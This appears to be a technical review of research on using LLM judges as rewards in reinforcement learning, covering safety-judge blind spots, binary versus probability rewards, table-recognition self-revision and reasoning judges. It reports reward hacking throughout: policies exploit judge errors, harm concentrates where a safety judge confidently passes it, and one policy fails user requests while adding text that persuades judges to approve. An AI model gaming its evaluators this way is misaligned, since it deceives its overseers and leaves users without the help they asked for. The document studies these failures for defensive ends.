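Developers test a judge on a fixed set of outputs, but training keeps changing the outputs the judge has to score. Suppose a judge catches 95% of bluntly harmful answers and 20% of indirectly harmful ones. If 90% of the harmful answers in the test set are blunt, it catches 87.5% of all harmful answers there. Training then penalizes the blunt answers and leaves most of the indirect ones alone. Once the two kinds are equally common, the judge catches only 57.5%, with the same weights and prompt.

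### A fixed judge whose errors grow

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this effect on grade-school mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Small Qwen2.5 models wrote solutions, and a frozen judge that did not see the right answer gave the probability that each solution was correct. Wang calibrated those probabilities on solutions the models wrote before training, then used them as the reward in GRPO. The cut-off for accepting a solution also stayed fixed, at the score that accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start.

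The table shows three of the judges that trained the smaller policy, which has 0.5 billion parameters.

| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Wrong solutions accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy on new problems, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43% | 99% | 33% → 2% |

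The OLMo judge's rejection rate on solutions to new problems fell from 38% to almost zero, while the share of those solutions that were wrong rose from 67% to 98%. By the end of the run, the policy would have met a budget on the judge's rejection rate. The calibration at the start didn't prevent this, because it applied to solutions that the policy no longer wrote.

Part of the flat accuracy has another cause. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 percentage points, but the smaller policy still showed no clear gain within 150 steps. The growth in wrongly accepted solutions doesn't depend on that comparison. Judges that ranked solutions better at the start were usually exploited less, so a ranking test is still useful for choosing a judge.

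*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports the same pattern in short GRPO runs, where acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

### A safety judge as the reward

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues looked for this problem in safety training. They used a reward with no budget or multiplier. On harmful prompts, the reward is 1 minus the harm probability from Jev, the commercial decision model that Han also used. In constrained training, a penalty of λ times that probability also pushes the policy towards lower harm probabilities, so the policy could exploit the same errors. The experiment can't show where a multiplier would settle. Its reward also always favours a lower harm probability, whereas a multiplier can fall to zero once the policy is within budget.

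The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps, with eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the training set. The rest were borderline or harmless, and the policy lost reward for refusing them.

In the validation protocol, researchers fix the judge's question and a confidence threshold before training. They then measure the judge's errors on human-labelled responses, train a policy while two other models track the harm the judge misses, and have people read a sample of responses from late in training.

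Confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the harm probability. The threshold is 0.93, the lowest confidence at which at least 95% of verdicts on 100 labelled responses were right. A response with a harm probability below 0.07 therefore passes as confidently safe. Some set-ups send uncertain responses to a stronger judge, but confidently safe ones don't get that second check.

On a public set of 1,609 labelled responses, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful ones, or 11%, and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two open safety classifiers did about as badly when the researchers also set aside the fifth of verdicts each classifier was least certain about. One of them, Llama Guard 3, missed 15 of the same 30 responses. It would have missed about three if its errors were independent of Jev's. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced Jev's confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful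 responses, but would have sent 63% of all responses to the stronger judge.

Such misses are compatible with good calibration, and Jev's calibration error on this set was only 0.014. If a judge gives 1,000 answers a harm probability of 0.03 and 30 of them are harmful, its average is exactly right. But if training makes answers like those 30 more common, the average will be too low, because the judge will keep scoring them near 0.03.

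### The share of missed harm and its amount

Lee and colleagues track confident misses with two measures. One is their share of all harmful responses, and the other is their amount among all responses to harmful prompts. The two can move in opposite directions:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to harmful prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful responses | 100 | 20 |
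| Harmful responses confidently passed | 10 | 5 |
| Share of the harm that passes | 10% | 25% |
| Amount among all responses | 1.0% | 0.5% |

In this example, harm that the judge catches and harm that it misses both decline during training, but the caught harm declines faster. The paper calls this concentration. If the judge had passed 15 harmful responses late in training instead of 5, the rate of missed harm would have risen to 1.5%, which the paper calls escape.

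The amount is the more useful figure for a budget. A confident miss has a true cost of 1 and a judged cost near 0, so an amount of 1.5% puts the judge's average about 0.015 below the true rate. Under Han's mean-bias proposition, the constraint then allows that much more harm, unless scores on harmless responses offset the error. An error of 0.015 is small relative to a budget of 0.10, but it is most of a budget of 0.02. The share indicates how much of the remaining harm further training with the same judge cannot remove.

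### Eleven runs with probabilities, two with verdicts

To measure harm during training, the researchers had Qwen3Guard, another safety classifier, score every response without affecting the reward. They compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299. A reward passes if missed harm falls by more than chance can explain, and fails if missed harm rises by more than that. Otherwise, human readers decide.

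The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability. The fall was clear in seven and could have been chance in the other four. The amount fell in ten of the 11 when judged by a second model, gpt-oss-120b. The share of harm that passed rose in most runs, so the usual result was concentration.

They also trained two Llama policies with a pass-or-fail version of the reward, which is 1 if the harm probability is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The table compares these with the two main probability runs on Llama, using Qwen3Guard's labels.

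| Reward | Harmful responses | Share confidently passed | Amount confidently passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Pass or fail, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Pass or fail, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

In the last run, total harm fell by about a third, but the harm that Jev passed with high confidence nearly doubled. The rest, which Jev flagged or rated with low confidence, fell by half, from 17.5% to 8.7%. A developer who tracked only that part would have overestimated the improvement.

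Part of the explanation is probably that pass-or-fail rewards seldom distinguish between answers. With these rewards, all eight responses got the same reward in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, so those groups provided no training signal for GRPO. When the rewards were probabilities, this happened in 70% to 75% of groups. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found a similar contrast for a search agent, where rewards differed within 44.6% of groups under a graded score but only 6.5% under a binary one.

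Lee and colleagues also argue that binary rewards produce an oversized signal in groups where the rewards differ, since their standard deviation there was about 0.41, compared with 0.06 for probabilities. But GRPO divides by that standard deviation, which removes most of the difference in size. Sparse signals also don't explain why harm moved to responses that Jev confidently passed. When the researchers split the results by topic, the increase was clear only for medical and mental-health prompts, and they did not confirm that pattern with the second reference model.

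The evidence against binary rewards comes from two runs of one model, but it is still a reason to train the policy on probabilities, even when the budget limits a pass-or-fail violation rate.

When the classifier WildGuard replaced Jev as the source of the reward, missed harm stayed flat as measured by one reference model, Qwen3Guard, but rose in both runs as measured by the other, gpt-oss-120b. The rise was clear in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of the 310 late responses behind the increase as unsafe, so a developer using it as the only reference would have seen no problem.

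### Safer policies and the cost in helpfulness

Benchmarks with separate graders show that training on Jev's probability made the policies much safer. HarmBench tests a model on 300 harmful requests and grades the answers with its own classifier. The original Llama model complied with 28.7% of the requests. After training, the two main runs complied with 4.0% and 15.3%. The second run had complied with only 1.3% a hundred steps earlier, so results from a single checkpoint can be misleading.

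The trained policies were less helpful than the original model. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 ordinary instructions, gpt-oss-120b chose their answers over the original's only 23% and 34% of the time. The researchers then added a reward term on borderline and harmless prompts, based on Jev's rating from 0 to 4 of how well each answer fulfilled the request. This raised the rates to 59% and 53%, and HarmBench compliance fell to 1.7% and 3.3%. The new answers were shorter than the original model's, so a bias toward long answers doesn't explain the gain.

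The repair worked less well for Qwen, whose repaired policies still lost to the original model, with win rates of 44% and 47%. One of these policies also refused 70% of harmless requests chosen to look harmful, up from 18% before training. Nobody checked the AlpacaEval preferences against human ones.

### What human readers found

Two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with the probability reward. Among 60 responses that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe or controversial, the final human label was "harmful" for only 13%. Qwen3Guard, the reference model, therefore overstated the harm Jev missed by a factor of roughly seven. When Jev and Qwen3Guard both rated a response safe, people nearly always agreed.

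The human labels are uncertain too. The annotators agreed little better than chance, and if one annotator's harmful label is enough to count a case as harmful, the 13% becomes 33%. Under the final labels, the whole sample contained ten confident misses, but none was labeled harmful by both annotators, so these may be borderline cases rather than obvious failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten, so a stronger language model was a poor substitute for a human reader here.

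The audit estimates how much missed harm remained at the end, but not whether it had grown. It also didn't cover the pass-or-fail runs. If people had rejected Qwen3Guard's labels there at the same rate, the 3.74% in the second of those runs would shrink to about 0.5%. The finding of escape therefore depends on a reference model known to overcount harm, although its errors could have created the increase only if they had changed during training.

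### Checking again after an update

TypeSafe released a new version of Jev during the study. The researchers re-scored all 4,324 labelled items with it for $0.14 and found 29 confident misses instead of 30, and again no confident false alarms. The two versions gave the same verdict on 98.2% to 99.3% of items, depending on the dataset. The researchers kept the threshold of 0.93 because the new version's confident verdicts were 97.3% accurate. Choosing the threshold again would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two of the 100 calibration items.

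For a budget, a developer can also compare the two versions' average probabilities on the re-scored items without any further scoring. The protocol also includes repeating the training test with the new version, because stable errors on old responses don't show what a policy will learn to exploit.

### A neutral average in table recognition

A judge can also steer outputs without any training. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert pictures of tables into web-page code. The same model then scored the result from 0 to 100, listed errors, and used that feedback to revise it. After seven revisions, a program scored all eight versions from 0 to 1 by comparing them with the correct table.

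| Change from first to last version | 476 financial tables | 272 tables from mixed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Tables that improved | 23.9% | 20.6% |
| Tables that got worse | 41.6% | 25.7% |
| Tables that lost more than 0.10 | 11.8% | 4.4% |

Revision badly damaged 12 of the 272 tables, but the average for the mixed documents suggests it was harmless because gains elsewhere offset those losses. Very safe answers can offset harmful ones in the same way under a limit on average cost. A separate limit on the share of severe losses would have revealed the damage, provided that the losses were calculated from the program's measurements.

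The judge's own scores were too coarse and unstable for this purpose. When two versions of a table differed, the judge gave them equal scores in 49% of pairs for the financial tables and 38% for the others. When it rated the same version three times, all three scores matched only 69% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring version, or the earliest in a tie, gave worse financial tables on average than keeping the first version. For the mixed documents, this method achieved 28% of the possible improvement.

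Kim removed the list of errors from the prompt and found the same average decline on 99 financial tables, so bad feedback was not the main cause of the damage. In a later test without feedback, an instruction to preserve the table's structure cut severe losses from 3.6% to 0.8% on the financial tables. Severe losses also fell from 2.2% to 0.7% on the other tables, but that drop could be chance. The instruction didn't improve the average.

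The program also counts some harmless formatting differences as errors, and no human assessed whether the tables were usable. The study shows that a judge can fail to guide revisions even when the model's weights stay fixed.

### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta and Yale, tests whether a judge gives better training signals when it writes out its reasoning. A gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, defined quality by scoring responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores, some with reasoning and some without, then used them as judges to train policies for up to 1,200 steps.

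In the table, an agreement of 100 would mean that a judge gave exactly the gold judge's scores on a fixed test set.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| The same, with written criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | low |
| 4 billion, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | low |
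| 4 billion, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | high |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | high |

A judge's agreement on the test set did not predict how the gold judge would rate the policies trained against it. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than one point in agreement, but the gold judge gave high ratings only to policies trained against one of them. All of these judges ended up giving nearly the maximum score to the policies trained against them.

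The high gold scores are weaker evidence for reasoning judges than they seem. The researchers inspected 100 outputs from the most successful policy and found that it consistently failed to do what the user had asked and added text that led judges to approve of the failure. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times, but this did not solve the problem. The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In creative writing, this 8-billion-parameter Llama policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

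A second judge is therefore not always an independent check. The successful training judges were trained on the gold judge's reasoning, so they may have acquired its weaknesses, and a policy that learned to exploit a training judge could also exploit the gold judge. If cost were defined as 9 minus the score, both judges' scores would have given a cost near zero for answers that were useless to the person who asked.

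### The case for training on judges

Training against a judge can still improve a policy on measures the judge doesn't control. The HarmBench results are the strongest example here because compliance fell by almost 90% or more in both Llama runs with the helpfulness term, as graded by a classifier not used in training. In Han's experiment, which did use budgets, calibrating the constraint lowered the share of attacks that succeeded at least once in three tries from 19.2% to 10.3%, as scored by a judge that never supplied a reward.

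Other designs make a judge harder to exploit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics with a weaker, frozen Gemini model as the judge. With ordinary training, the policy quickly learned to exploit the judge. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed accurate throughout training and the policy reached higher peak accuracy on problems with known answers. The method needs careful balancing, because the critic can also learn to mislead the judge.

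*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) combined several judges, giving more weight to confident ones and ignoring answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. The resulting policies beat those trained with any single judge on a health benchmark and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with known answers. Simply averaging the judges' scores did not beat using the best single judge. But disagreement can't reveal errors that all the judges share, and the safety judges in the Jev study shared many.

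### Measuring the true cost separately

A policy can meet a limit on its judged cost either by becoming safer or by producing answers whose cost the judge underestimates. The judge's average rating doesn't distinguish between the two, so the developer needs another measurement of the true cost. For harmful answers, that usually means having people label a random sample of the policy's current responses, including those the judge rated acceptable.

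Suppose the true rate of harmful answers must stay below 10%, and a pass-or-fail judge flags 8%. The policy complies if less than 2% of all answers are harmful ones that the judge passed. If people read 150 randomly chosen passed answers and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident that the rate among passed answers is below 2%. The developer has to set the judge's limit at 8%, because if the multiplier settles with 10% of answers flagged, there is no margin for harm the judge missed. As with a conformal cut-off, the developer needs newly labelled answers after each round of training.

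Finding the missed harm isn't enough for the policy to learn how to avoid it. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a minimal example with two actions and a cost budget of zero. The safe action has a reward and true cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward and true cost of 1. The cost model was never trained on examples of the harm and predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The policy picks the unsafe action because it has the higher reward and its predicted cost is within budget.

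If the multiplier responds to the true cost instead, it rises at every update, but the penalty stays at zero for both actions, so the policy keeps choosing the unsafe one. The constraint can't change the policy's behaviour until the developer corrects the judge's scores for those outputs.
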